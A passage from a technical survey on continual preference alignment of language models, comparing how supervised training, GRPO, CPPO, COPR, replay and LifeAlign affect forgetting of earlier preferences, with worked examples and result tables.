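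Even correct examples can cause forgetting if they favour one phrasing. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, analysed a linear model that answers yes-or-no questions, with several phrasings for each answer. If the teacher always uses the same phrasing for "yes" but varies the phrasing for "no", supervised training raises the score of that "yes" phrasing for typical prompts in the new task. The model outputs the phrasing with the highest score, so it can now answer "yes" to prompts where "no" had scored only slightly higher. Reinforcement learning rewards all correct phrasings equally, so a model that doesn't already favour one won't start to. Liang and colleagues prove that after a short period of training, a model that started out perfect makes errors on the old task if the training was supervised, but none if it was reinforcement learning. However,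 all their tasks share one rule for which answer is correct, so the analysis doesn't cover tasks whose rewards conflict.

### Forgetting over ten visual tasks

Models trained on-policy can still forget a great deal over a longer sequence. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Lou, Guo and colleagues (2026) taught a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model to name 200 classes of image from the ImageNet-R dataset. The model trained on 20 new classes in each of ten stages, with five labelled images per class and no access to earlier images. The table gives averages over three class orders. Forgetting is the average drop from each stage's best earlier accuracy.

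| Training | Final accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, in sequence | 64.5% | 39.8 points |
| GRPO, in sequence | 74.7% | 20.0 points |
| GRPO, all classes together | 91.5% | – |

GRPO halved the forgetting but still lost 20 points. Joint training reached 91.5%, so most of the gap comes from interference. GRPO helped less on TinyImageNet, where forgetting fell only from 43.3 to 36.2 points.

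Lou and colleagues propose that forgetting occurs because the reward doesn't depend on drift, the distance from the previous stage's policy. Some answers that earned the maximum reward had drifted much further than others, but GRPO reinforced them equally. To test this explanation, they changed the rewards in later stages for groups in which every answer was correct. Rewarding only the answers with below-average drift reduced forgetting, and rewarding only those with above-average drift increased it. Their method, RaPO, builds a preference for low-drift answers into the reward, and it brought forgetting down to 4.7 points. The next section covers drift penalties more broadly.

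This complicates the argument of *RL's Razor*. On-policy training may favour nearby solutions on average but still reinforce some distant ones. Small changes can also add up, as they can when a DPO reference model is updated at every stage.

The kind of change mattered more than the algorithm. When the classes stayed the same and only the image style changed, as in DomainNet, forgetting was 1.3 points with supervised fine-tuning and 0.3 with GRPO. Lou and colleagues explain that new classes compete with old ones for the same answer, whereas new styles don't. During the class-by-class training, the prompt listed every class so far, but only the new names could be correct, so the model could learn to avoid the old ones.

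### A preference stage followed by four others

*Nemotron-Cascade* offers evidence from a full training pipeline that includes human preferences. Nvidia's researchers trained models of 8 and 14 billion parameters with RLHF, then on instruction-following, mathematics, programming and software engineering. They used GRPO throughout, with one update per batch and no KL penalty.

The table shows scores on two benchmarks across the stages. ArenaHard uses a language model to judge answers to difficult requests, as a stand-in for human preference. IFEval checks whether answers follow explicit constraints, such as a word limit. One 8-billion-parameter model is "dual-mode", meaning it can answer directly or reason first. The other two models always reason first.

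| After stage | ArenaHard: 8B dual-mode | 8B | 14B | IFEval: 8B dual-mode | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70.0 | 71.7 | 76.9 | 70.8 | 66.3 | 69.8 |
| RLHF | 90.1 | 89.9 | 93.1 | 50.1 | 45.5 | 56.2 |
| Instruction-following | 88.0 | 86.3 | 90.2 | 90.4 | 83.3 | 81.3 |
| Mathematics | 87.0 | 84.0 | 89.3 | 92.1 | 84.7 | 84.3 |
| Programming | 87.8 | 85.4 | 89.8 | 90.7 | 83.1 | 81.8 |
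| Software engineering | 87.9 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 90.2 | 83.7 | 81.9 |

The preference score rose by 16 to 20 points during RLHF and then fell by 2 to 4 points, or between a tenth and a quarter of the gain. Most of that drop came in the instruction-following stage, and the last two stages barely changed the score.

However, the researchers had protected the preference during the stage that threatened it most. In early experiments, they rewarded the models only for obeying constraints, and the preference score fell. A badly written summary earns full marks under such a rule if it stays below 300 words. For the models that always reason, they therefore kept the RLHF reward model in use:

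$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + \sigma(\hat{R}) & \text{if the answer obeys the constraints,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\hat{R}$ is the reward model's score relative to the other answers in the group. For the dual-mode model, they trained instruction-following only in the direct mode, while ArenaHard tested the reasoning mode. The small losses show that a preference can survive four later stages with such precautions, but not that on-policy training alone preserves it.

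RLHF lowered the IFEval score by 14 to 21 points, well below its level after supervised fine-tuning, even though the training was strictly on-policy. *Nemotron-Cascade* attributes the drop to similar prompts in RLHF and IFEval, and to a reward model that favours qualities at odds with strict constraints. The next stage more than restored the score because it trained directly on instruction following.

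The researchers reported much worse results when they reversed the two stages in the dual-mode model. But in the successor model, Yang and colleagues put instruction-following first and RLHF later. They also added joint training on several domains and the recovery step described earlier, so the best order probably depends on the rest of the pipeline.

### From skills to preferences

*Nemotron-Cascade* argues that reinforcement learning resists forgetting partly because the model keeps sampling old behaviours as long as they earn a reward. But the model answers only the current stage's prompts, so a stage on mathematics gives it no practice at refusing. The paper also concedes that forgetting may occur when a new reward sharply conflicts with an old one, for example when one favours short answers and the other detailed reasoning.

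Among the skill experiments, Chen, Razin and colleagues provide the closest evidence on preferences, because they included two safety tests among the old abilities. GRPO caused no noticeable drop in the average across all the old abilities. But the new tasks were instruction-following, general knowledge and arithmetic, none of which rewards unsafe answers.

A learned reward also weakens the argument about nearest solutions, which requires many equally good answers, as when every correct solution earns a 1. A reward model gives nearly every answer a different score. If training continued to the optimum with no penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the policy would write only the top-scoring answer to each prompt, wherever it had started. Staying close to the starting policy therefore depends on stopping early or on such a penalty.

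If the new reward favours exactly what an old preference forbids, even the nearest solution violates the old preference. Suppose a model refuses a certain kind of request 999 times in 1,000, and a new reward favours compliance. The nearest policy that always complies has a divergence of $\log 1{,}000 = 6.9$ from the original model, ten times what it would be if the model had complied half the time at the start.

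It may also never get there. With eight answers per prompt, the chance that at least one complies is

$$1 - 0.999^8 \approx 0.8\%.$$

In the other 99.2% of groups, every answer earns the same reward, so the weights don't change. The refusals survive mainly because the model hasn't learned the new preference. That is fine if the refusals should take priority. But if the hospital wants its toxicologists to get answers about lethal doses, the model should have learned the new preference, and a few worked examples would teach it faster.

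The results on skills are more encouraging for compatible preferences, such as physicians wanting the dose before the explanation. Many answers would satisfy such a preference, and the model probably writes some of them already. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would train one model on-policy and another offline on the same sequence of preference sets.

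## Can a penalty for leaving the old policy preserve old preferences?

A developer can penalise a policy for moving away from its starting point, rather than rely on the training method alone to keep it close. EWC penalises changes to the weights, while Learning without Forgetting (LwF), another standard continual-learning method, penalises changes in behaviour. LwF records the old model's outputs on the new stage's inputs and trains the new model to stay close to them, a technique called distillation.

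For preferences, the policy at stage $t$ should earn a high reward on new prompts while answering old prompts much as the previous policy did:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new},\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_t(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{old}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{t-1})\big].$$

The second term needs old prompts, which the developer may not have. It also protects everything the old policy did, including its mistakes. CPPO and COPR both change this formula so that the policy keeps mainly the better parts of its old behaviour.

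### CPPO's two weights

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *CPPO*, an early method for running RLHF in stages, argue that a policy should concentrate on answers it is likely to give, and that only old answers with high rewards are worth keeping. Few answers would pass strict cut-offs for probability and reward, so CPPO (continual proximal policy optimisation) uses all of them but gives each one two weights. The learning weight $u$ multiplies PPO's usual clipped objective, and the retention weight $v$ multiplies a penalty for changing the answer's probability:

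$$u(x,y)\, L_{\text{PPO}} \;-\; v(x,y)\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)\big)^2.$$

Training maximises the average of this expression, computed token by token, along with a standard term for PPO's estimate of expected reward. The penalty is the same whether a token's probability doubles or halves. Computing it requires only the old probability of each token in the answer, whereas a full KL divergence would require the probabilities of all 50,000 or so possible tokens at each position.

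CPPO sets the weights by comparing each answer's probability and reward with the batch averages. A value counts as high if it is at least 0.85 standard deviations above the average and low if it is at least that far below.

| Class of answer | Probability | Reward | Learning weight | Retention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance | High | High | Raised | Raised |
| Overfitting | High | Low | Raised | Lowered |
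| High-variance | Low | High | Raised | Lowered |
| Noisy | Low | Low | Lowered | Lowered |
| Normal | One or both near average | One or both near average | 1 | 1 |

High-performance answers are ones the policy already gives often and should keep giving. It also gives overfitting answers often but shouldn't, and a strong retention penalty would preserve that behaviour. High-variance answers are good but rare, and the penalty would keep them rare. CPPO gives noisy answers little weight because learning from them may encourage over-optimisation. If probabilities and rewards followed independent bell curves, about 84% of answers would be classed as normal, so the special weights would affect only a minority.

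The heuristic version of CPPO sets the weights with fixed formulas, which keep them between 0.5 and 2.5. If an answer's probability and reward are both 1.7 standard deviations above average, its learning and retention weights are both $1.7/0.85 = 2$. If its reward is instead 1.7 standard deviations below average, the learning weight stays at 2 and the retention weight falls to 0.5. The formulas printed for high-variance answers give the opposite of what the table requires, apparently by mistake.

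The learned version learns two weights for each answer in a batch. A short optimisation pushes the weights in the directions shown in the table while keeping them near 1, and CPPO discards them before the next batch. For the smaller of two test models, learning the weights took about 8 seconds per batch, compared with 400 seconds to generate the answers.

### Two stages of Reddit summaries

Zhang and colleagues tested CPPO on summaries of Reddit posts. The first stage used posts from a forum about relationships, and the second used posts from 28 other categories, such as books, travel and cooking. They assumed the developer had no access to the first stage's data during the second. The policy was GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters.

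A 1.3-billion-parameter reward model learned from about 52,000 comparisons in the first stage and 40,000 in the second. The second stage was run with and without memory aware synapses (MAS), a method that, like EWC, penalises changes to important weights but estimates their importance without labels. MAS roughly halved the reward model's forgetting. Accuracy on the earlier relationship comparisons fell from 74.4% to 72.0% with MAS and to 69.7% without it. Accuracy on the new comparisons was almost the same, at 74.8% with MAS and 75.0% without it.

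A separate 6.7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on all the comparisons, scored the summaries. Its scores have no fixed scale; for comparison, summaries written by people averaged 2.90. The last two rows of the table show CPPO with heuristic weights and then with learned weights.

| Method | Relationships, after stage 1 | Other topics, after stage 2 | Change on relationships in stage 2 | All topics, at the end |
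|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, unprotected reward model | 2.63 | 2.55 | −0.14 | 2.50 |
| PPO, reward model protected by MAS | 2.63 | 2.69 | −0.08 | 2.61 |
| PPO, retrained on both sets | 2.63 | 2.73 | −0.06 | 2.67 |
| PPO with EWC | 2.83 | 2.82 | −0.04 | 2.80 |
| PPO with LwF | 2.82 | 2.83 | −0.03 | 2.82 |
| CPPO, heuristic | 3.02 | 2.98 | +0.16 | 3.10 |
| CPPO, learned | 3.18 | 3.09 | +0.16 | 3.21 |

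The first two rows differ only in how the reward model was trained. Protecting the reward model against forgetting reduced the policy's forgetting from 0.14 to 0.08, which is direct evidence that forgetting in a text reward model can pass to the policy.

Forgetting was sometimes visible in the summaries. The relationship posts often mention boyfriends, but the later posts rarely do. After the second stage, the policy with no protection against forgetting summarised a woman's complaint about her boyfriend as "The boyfriend has been with his boyfriend for three years".

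CPPO was the only method whose score on the first set rose during the second stage. This suggests positive backward transfer, which is plausible because both sets reward good summaries and differ mainly in topic. For the same reason, the experiment provides little evidence about conflicting preferences.

Most of CPPO's lead also has little to do with forgetting. CPPO with learned weights was 0.55 ahead of PPO after the first stage, when there was no earlier preference to lose, and 0.60 ahead at the end. Even PPO with all the data scored below PPO with EWC, so missing data can't have been the main problem. Zhang and colleagues observed sudden jumps in PPO's divergence from the old policy and in its errors when estimating rewards. They also report that CPPO beat PPO on three single-stage tasks. In these experiments, the penalty seems to have helped mainly by making PPO more stable.

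In a human evaluation on 100 posts with a larger policy, CPPO's summaries had an average rating of 4.73, compared with 4.37 for PPO, 4.76 for ChatGPT and 4.90 for human-written summaries. The automatic scorer had instead ranked the human-written summaries below CPPO's. Longer training can widen the gap between different measures of quality. After 100,000 steps, the policy's score from its own reward model was far higher than its score from the separate one, a sign of over-optimisation.

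CPPO's advantage was much smaller with 7-billion-parameter Llama models. These learned from Stanford Human Preferences, a collection of comparisons from 18 Reddit forums, in three stages of six forums each, grouped so that a reward model trained on one group would do badly on the others. On a scale from 0 to 1, CPPO with learned weights finished at 0.890 and PPO at 0.874. Backward transfer was −0.013 for CPPO and −0.017 for PPO, with standard deviations of about 0.03 over three runs, so the experiment doesn't show that CPPO forgot less. Retraining on all the data finished at 0.879 and forgot almost nothing.

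### COPR's target

In *COPR*, Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2025) train the policy without reinforcement learning. Their method, continual optimal policy regularisation, first circulated in 2023 as COPF. It calculates how likely the policy should be to give each ranked answer, relative to the others, and trains the policy to match those relative probabilities.

The calculation starts from the formula behind DPO. With the previous policy as the reference, the best policy $\pi_t^*(y \mid x)$ equals $\pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)\, e^{r_t(x,y)/\beta}$ divided by the intractable sum $Z_t(x)$. DPO removes that sum by comparing two answers. COPR instead looks only at the $J$ answers that people have ranked, a finite set $Y$, and calculates each one's share of their combined probability:

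$$P_t^*(y) = \frac{\pi_t^*(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y' \in Y} \pi_t^*(y' \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)\, e^{r_t(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y' \in Y} \pi_{t-1}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r_t(x,y')/\beta}}.$$

The factor $1/Z_t(x)$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels, as does any constant added to all the rewards.

COPR takes the rewards from the ranking itself. If $j = 1$ is the worst answer and $j = J$ the best, the reward is

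$$r_j = s\,\frac{2j - J - 1}{J - 1}.$$

This rises in equal steps from $-s$ to $s$, where $s$ is a random number between 0 and 1 drawn from a Beta distribution with parameters $J-1$ and 2. The average of $s$ is 1/3 for two answers and 1/2 for three. Equal steps are justified because, at the start of training with the ordinary ranking loss, each comparison an answer wins raises its score by the same amount, and each one it loses lowers its score by that amount.

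These rewards have a limit, so the target does too. DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin between the preferred and rejected answers grows, which can push the preferred answer's share towards 100%. COPR stops changing the policy once the policy reaches the target shares.

Writing $P_\theta(y)$ for the current policy's shares, the fitting loss is

$$J_t^{\text{fit}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{J}\sum_{y \in Y}\big(\log P_\theta(y) - \log P_t^*(y)\big)^2\right].$$

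The squared error gives all the ranked answers equal weight. A KL divergence would weight them by the current policy's shares, so a good answer that the policy rarely generates would get little weight. COPR's loss for the new stage, $J_t$, combines the squared error with a supervised loss on the best answer.

To protect earlier preferences, COPR stores a sample of old prompts with their ranked answers and target shares. It doesn't need to keep or run the old models. Let $C_i(\theta)$ be the fitting loss on the stored examples from set $i$, and $d_i$ its value when the current stage began. The policy should learn the new set without letting any $C_i$ rise above $d_i$. COPR turns this constrained problem into

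$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_t(\theta) + \sum_{i<t} \lambda_i \big(C_i(\theta) - d_i\big).$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is a Lagrange multiplier, which acts as a price for breaking the limit on set $i$. COPR alternates between updating the weights and updating the prices:

$$\ln \lambda_i \leftarrow \ln \lambda_i + a\,\lambda_i\,\big(C_i(\theta) - d_i\big),$$

where $a$ is a step size. The price rises while the policy is further from its old target than when the stage began, and falls when it is closer.

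### One prompt with three answers

Suppose someone asks how much of a common painkiller an adult can take. Answer A gives the dose and the daily maximum, B gives only the dose, and C only recommends reading the label. Physicians prefer A to B and B to C. The previous policy produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.01, 0.03 and 0.06. (The probability of an exact text is usually far lower, but only the ratios matter.) With $s = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the rewards divided by $\beta$ are 1, 0 and −1.

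| Answer | Old probability | Old share | Multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ | Target share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 10% | 0.0272 | 34% |
| B | 0.03 | 30% | 0.0300 | 38% |
| C | 0.06 | 60% | 0.0221 | 28% |

The fitting loss starts at 0.72. Fitting the target would more than triple A's share and halve C's, but the policy would still give B slightly more often than A, contrary to the physicians' ranking. With $\beta = 0.1$, A's target share would be 98%, so $\beta$ determines how far the new ranking can override the previous policy.

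Suppose training stops when the three answers have shares of 30%, 38% and 32%, leaving a fitting loss of 0.012. COPR stores the prompt, its answers and their target shares. In the next stage, on legal questions, the loss limit for this example is 0.012. If the shares drift to 20%, 35% and 45%, the loss rises to 0.176. With a step size of 1, the next update raises the penalty weight from 1 to 1.18, and the weight keeps rising until the policy moves back towards its target.

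COPR keeps the target fixed but resets the limit $d_i$ at the start of every stage, so the limit can change. If the legal stage ends with a loss of 0.05 on the painkiller example, the next stage only has to keep that loss below 0.05. Small violations can therefore accumulate, although the old target still pulls the policy back whenever the penalty weight is above zero.

Matching the shares doesn't guarantee that the policy gives these answers as often as it should. All three probabilities could fall to a tenth of their proper values without affecting the fitting loss. Zhang and colleagues prove that the policy is optimal if its shares match for every possible subset of answers, but real data contain only a few answers per prompt. Suppose the optimal policy gives the ranked answers with a total probability of $p$, and the trained policy gives each of them $\gamma$ times as often as it should.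 The divergence between the two is then at least

$$\gamma p \log \gamma + (1 - \gamma p)\log\frac{1 - \gamma p}{1 - p}.$$

For $p = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, this is 0.49, even with a perfect fitting loss. The supervised loss on the best answer is meant to prevent such a fall.

### How much COPR preserved

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-7B on three tasks in order: answering questions from HH-RLHF, summarising Reddit posts, and continuing film reviews in a positive tone. For each task, a different automatic scorer rated the model's responses to 1,000 test prompts. The DPO baseline replayed 5% of the examples from earlier tasks, and the EWC baseline used supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers.

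| Method | Questions | Summaries | Reviews | Average | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, with EWC | 0.792 | 0.771 | 0.645 | 0.736 | −0.013 |
| CPPO, learned weights | 0.821 | 0.756 | 0.649 | 0.742 | −0.031 |
| DPO with replay | 0.828 | 0.775 | 0.672 | 0.758 | −0.024 |
| COPR | 0.866 | 0.789 | 0.680 | 0.778 | −0.019 |
| RLHF, retrained on all data | 0.867 | 0.799 | 0.692 | 0.786 | – |

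COPR had the highest average score of the methods that didn't retrain on everything. It lost more on earlier tasks than EWC did, but it had learned more to begin with. Its scores were close to those of full retraining, though the retraining scores varied a lot between runs (standard deviations of 0.04 to 0.07).

DPO with replay also produced more repetitive text than COPR. The share of two-word sequences that were distinct was 0.42 for DPO, 0.66 for COPR and 0.69 for human-written text. This fits the argument that DPO keeps widening its margins on the replayed examples. GPT-4 and human raters also favoured COPR, but the human ratings started from GPT-4's, so they aren't independent evidence.

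The ranking changed on the three groups of Reddit forums. CPPO scored 0.890 on average, COPR 0.877 and DPO with replay 0.858. COPR showed almost no forgetting (−0.001), compared with −0.013 for CPPO, though the difference is well within the variation between runs. Zhang and colleagues attribute CPPO's contrasting results to its reward model, which MAS protects better when only the domain changes than when the task changes.

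Removing parts of COPR in the three-task experiment shows which ones mattered most.

| Version of COPR | Average | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.778 | −0.019 |
| Without the supervised loss | 0.772 | −0.017 |
| With every $\lambda_i$ fixed at 1 | 0.759 | −0.028 |
| With ordinary replay in place of the constraints | 0.752 | −0.025 |
| Without the fitting loss | 0.733 | −0.044 |
| Without the constraints | 0.712 | −0.056 |

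Removing the constraints, which also removed all use of old examples, lowered the average by 0.066. Ordinary replay of those examples recovered 0.040 of that. The constraints added another 0.026, but only 0.007 of this remained when their weights were fixed. So most of the benefit came from using old examples, and most of the rest came from adjusting how much they counted. The supervised loss made little difference, which suggests that the ranked answers' total probability wasn't falling much in this experiment.

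The method differs between two preprints. *COPR* (2024) used a KL fitting loss and fixed rewards with no random scale. Its average was nearly the same, at 0.774, but its backward transfer of −0.029 was slightly worse than that of DPO with replay. Averages ranged from 0.762 to 0.784 across other task orders and from 0.751 to 0.796 across other base models. Backward transfer depended more on the order, ranging from −0.006 to −0.049.

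An earlier version, *COPR* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2024), had no Lagrange multiplier and replayed only 1% of the old data. Its two reward schemes averaged 0.863 and 0.855, compared with 0.848 for DPO with replay. The scores on summaries and reviews are much higher than those in the later experiments, so the averages aren't comparable across versions.

In that preprint, Zhang and colleagues also gave the policy a scoring module, a small extra output trained on the ranked answers to predict a reward. After learning from labelled comparisons, the model could rank new answers itself and learn from those rankings. On the Reddit forums, it averaged 0.897 when every group of forums had human labels, 0.902 when one group lacked them and 0.887 when two did. They don't report how much results varied between runs, so the small rise may be chance.

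The scoring module reduces the need for labels only when new preferences resemble the old ones. If the hospital's model had learned its scoring from everyday users' preferences, it would rank clinical answers by those preferences, and it could not learn what physicians prefer from unlabelled clinical text alone. The module also shares its lower layers with the policy, so later training could change its scores.

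### Telling mistakes from preferences

By itself, a penalty for leaving the old policy protects mistakes as well as preferences worth keeping. If the hospital's old model often recommended a dangerous combination of drugs, LwF would discourage the new model from changing that advice, just as it would discourage the new model from dropping a refusal.

CPPO uses the reward to distinguish the two, which works only if the reward model still rewards responses that follow the old preference. Suppose the physicians' comparisons have trained it to give low scores to all refusals. The policy often refuses a certain kind of dosing question, so those refusals have high probability and low reward. CPPO classes them as overfitting, raises their learning weight and lowers their retention weight. The refusals would then be easier to remove than under a uniform penalty. Zhang and colleagues assume that the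 continually trained reward model roughly agrees with its predecessor on old prompts. With MAS, that was reasonable for Reddit summaries, where the reward model lost 2.4 points of accuracy, but it would fail where a new preference contradicts an old one.

COPR's old targets don't depend on the new reward, so new comparisons can't make an old refusal count as a mistake. But each target starts from the previous policy's probabilities. In the painkiller example, the previous policy gave C such a high probability that the target still gives it 28%. COPR would then train the policy to keep that share in every later stage.

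A developer may also want to remove a preference from the model, for instance after a medical body withdraws a guideline. COPR makes this fairly simple if the outdated comparisons form their own set, because the developer can delete that set's constraint. CPPO has no equivalent control, because its penalty doesn't record which preference an answer came from.

### The cost to new learning

A strong penalty can preserve the old policy by preventing the model from learning. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy multiplies the old policy's odds of one answer over another by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the old policy gives the newly preferred one 10% of the time. If that answer earns one more point of reward, its share rises to more than 99.9% with $\beta = 0.1$, but only to 23% with $\beta = 1$,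 however long the training lasts.

The CPPO experiments show this drawback. Plain PPO with the retention penalty was more stable than PPO without it but learned slowly. When Zhang and colleagues kept CPPO's learning weights but gave every answer a retention weight of 1, the first-stage score was 2.48, below plain PPO's 2.63. Setting the retention weight to 0 made training unstable, and the score fell further to 2.01. CPPO relaxes the penalty for the answers that most need to change, which raised the score to 3.02 with heuristic weights and 3.18 with learned ones.

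COPR applies its penalty to old prompts, so it doesn't directly oppose changes in the answers to new ones. Preserving old preferences and learning new ones can still conflict because both depend on the same model weights, and COPR's adjustable coefficients are meant to keep either goal from dominating. The penalty did no visible harm on the last task, film reviews, where COPR scored 0.680 and DPO with replay scored 0.672.

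### Old prompts are hard to do without

In theory, CPPO's penalty covers old prompts, but the published algorithm applies it only to answers generated for the current stage's prompts, so it can run without old data. The task for both cooking and relationship posts is to write a short, accurate summary, so holding the policy steady on one probably helps with the other. Holding it steady on clinical questions would do much less to preserve its behavior on requests for help poisoning someone.

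Such a penalty has some use, because in the skill experiments of Shenfeld and colleagues, divergence on the new task's prompts predicted how much a model forgot. But low divergence on those prompts can't confirm that the model has kept a particular refusal. To check that, the developer has to test the model on prompts that should produce the refusal.

COPR avoids this problem by storing old prompts, but a hospital that downloaded a model without its training data has none to store. The hospital could write its own dangerous requests, record the original model's answers and penalise any departure from them. But without rankings, it would copy the old policy's mistakes along with its refusals unless someone checked the answers first.

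A developer who did keep the data may not need much of it. In *COPR*'s tests, storing 1% of the old examples gave an average of 0.764 and a backward transfer of −0.041, while storing 10% gave 0.784 and −0.019.

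## How far does replaying earlier comparisons go?

Most of COPR's benefit came from a small store of old examples. Plain replay mixes such examples into later training without COPR's targets or constraints.

The store of earlier comparisons is called a replay buffer. DPO also needs the reference model's log-probability for both answers in each comparison. The developer can save these two numbers with the comparison, or recompute them if the reference model is still available.

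In the earlier example with two weights, suppose one comparison in five comes from set A and the rest from B. The weight on detail still falls at first, because the model is wrong about B and already right about A. It reaches a low of about 1.2 when B's margin is 2.8, and then rises again. Without replay, it would be 1.0 at that point and still falling towards zero. But if B directly contradicted A, replay would only produce a compromise, as joint training does.

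A fixed-size buffer also needs a rule for what to discard. LifeAlign, the method of Li and colleagues, shuffles the whole buffer together with each new set. After training, it adds a random 20% of the new set to the buffer and removes the oldest entries if there isn't enough room. If the buffer holds 3,000 comparisons and each stage adds 1,000, the first set is gone after the fourth stage. That is a poor rule for a hierarchy whose first set is the one about poisons. The developer could reserve space for each set instead.

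*Beyond Reward Scoring* (2026) uses a different rule for a model that answers prompts and a critic that judges the answers. Its buffer accepts only examples that the two haven't yet judged correctly, and permanently removes each one once they do. This concentrates training on unsolved cases, but if later training damages a preference the model has already learned, the buffer would have no examples of it left to replay.

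When an old preference is no longer valid, replay will keep training the model on it until someone removes its comparisons from the buffer, so each entry should include its date and the set it came from.

### A loss that eases off

LifeAlign also changes the DPO loss. With $s = \sigma(\text{margin})$, DPO's loss on a comparison is $-\log s$, and LifeAlign's "focalized" loss is

$$L = -(1-s)^2 \log s.$$

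The added weight $(1-s)^2$ shrinks as the margin grows, so comparisons the model has already learned count for less. Li and colleagues argue that repeatedly training on these comparisons causes drift that overrides earlier preferences.

They also claim that for margins of zero or below, the weight stays close to 1 and the loss is nearly identical to DPO's. This is wrong at a margin of zero, where $s = 0.5$, so the weight is 0.25 and the loss is 0.17, compared with 0.69 for DPO. Their diagram also shows a weight of 0.25 at that point. The weight rises above 0.9 only when the margin is below about −2.9.

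The weight doesn't fully determine how hard a comparison pushes on the model, because the weight itself changes with the margin. Differentiating both losses gives the strength of LifeAlign's push as a fraction of DPO's:

$$(1-s)^2 - 2s(1-s)\log s.$$

| DPO margin | $s$ | Weight $(1-s)^2$ | Push compared with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 118% |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 105% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 60% |
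| 1 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.002 | 0.7% |

The claim therefore holds reasonably well for the push at clearly negative margins, but not at zero. New comparisons start near zero when the policy is close to the reference model, so LifeAlign learns them more gently than DPO does from the start.

The main effect of the new loss is probably similar to stopping early. In the two-weight example, training on B until its margin reached 8 erased A's preference. Under the new loss, the push from B has already dropped to 4% of DPO's when B's margin is 2. But the loss also weakens the push from A's replayed comparisons, to 4% of DPO's at a margin of 2 and 15% at 1.2, so the buffer does little for A until A's margin has shrunk.

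The loss also depends on the choice of reference model. LifeAlign's formula uses the "unadapted" model, so a well-learned old comparison has a large margin. If a developer reset the reference at every stage, old and new comparisons would all start with a margin of zero and therefore the same loss.

### Trimming the update

The third part of LifeAlign, called consolidation, edits the adapter after each stage. It begins with a singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. LifeAlign keeps patterns, strongest first, until their squared strengths make up at least 90% of the total for all patterns. If the strengths are 4, 2 and 1, their squares are 16, 4 and 1. The first two patterns account for 95% of the total, so LifeAlign drops the third as noise.

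LifeAlign assumes that small changes are noise. The decomposition gives the closest simpler version of a matrix, but LifeAlign applies it to LoRA's two thin matrices separately. The product of those matrices is what changes the model, and simplifying each one separately doesn't guarantee the closest simpler version of that product.

LifeAlign then compares the trimmed update $\Delta$ with the updates it kept from earlier stages. It splits $\Delta$ into a part $\Delta_\parallel$ that is a combination of those earlier updates and a part $\Delta_\perp$ at right angles to all of them, and adds

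$$\Delta_\perp + \lambda\,\Delta_\parallel, \qquad \lambda = 0.5,$$

to the weights the model had before the stage.

In the two-weight example, training on A moved the weights by $(2, 0)$, and training on B until its margin was 2 moved them by $(-0.8, 1.6)$. The overlapping part of the second update is $(-0.8, 0)$. Halving this part puts the weights at $(1.6, 1.6)$, where both margins are 1.6. Keeping all of it would give A a margin of 1.2 and B a margin of 2. Removing it entirely, with $\lambda = 0$, would keep A's margin at 2 but reduce B's to 1.2.

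The overlapping part can help earlier learning as well as conflict with it, although Li and colleagues describe it as the conflicting part. If training on B had moved the weights by $(0.8, 1.6)$, it would have strengthened A, and LifeAlign would have halved that gain too. The projection in *HPSv3++* avoids this by acting only when two gradients oppose each other.

The overlap may also be small. By the sixth stage, the earlier updates span at most five directions. A matrix with 4,096 rows and a rank of 8 has 32,768 entries, so a random update would have only about 1% of its length in those five directions. Halving the overlap can matter only if updates from different stages resemble each other far more than random updates would. Performance peaked at $\lambda = 0.5$, which suggests that they do. Li and colleagues' explanation for the peak seems reversed, though. They write that lower values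 preserve too little old knowledge, but under the formula, lowering $\lambda$ removes more of the overlap.

### Six preference sets in sequence

Li and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on six sets of data in order: Capybara-Preferences (following instructions), HC3 (matching human experts' answers), the harmlessness data and then the helpfulness data from HH-RLHF, Safe-RLHF, and TruthfulQA. In the TruthfulQA data, the preferred answers are true and the rejected ones repeat misconceptions. At each stage, they used supervised fine-tuning first and then preference training.

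The table gives backward transfer and the final score, first averaged over BLEU-4, ROUGE-L and the language-model judge, then for the judge alone. ER is simple replay, with 3,000 stored examples making up 20% of each later stage's data. GEM, from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, blocks updates that would raise the loss on stored examples.

| Method | Backward transfer | Final score | Backward transfer, judge | Final score, judge |
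|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | −13.36 | 22.34 | −9.21 | 39.72 |
| GEM | −11.90 | 25.93 | −10.47 | 45.15 |
| O-LoRA | −10.46 | 23.50 | −18.28 | 48.66 |
| EWC | −8.75 | 26.09 | −11.82 | 46.15 |
| CPPO, re-implemented | −8.40 | 25.89 | −10.20 | 46.05 |
| ER | −4.46 | 32.22 | −6.66 | 49.11 |
| L2P | +1.85 | 18.81 | +3.26 | 34.04 |
| LifeAlign | +0.91 | 37.67 | +1.31 | 57.42 |
| A separate model for each set | – | 36.94 | – | 54.84 |
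| Joint training on all sets | – | 38.00 | – | 57.01 |

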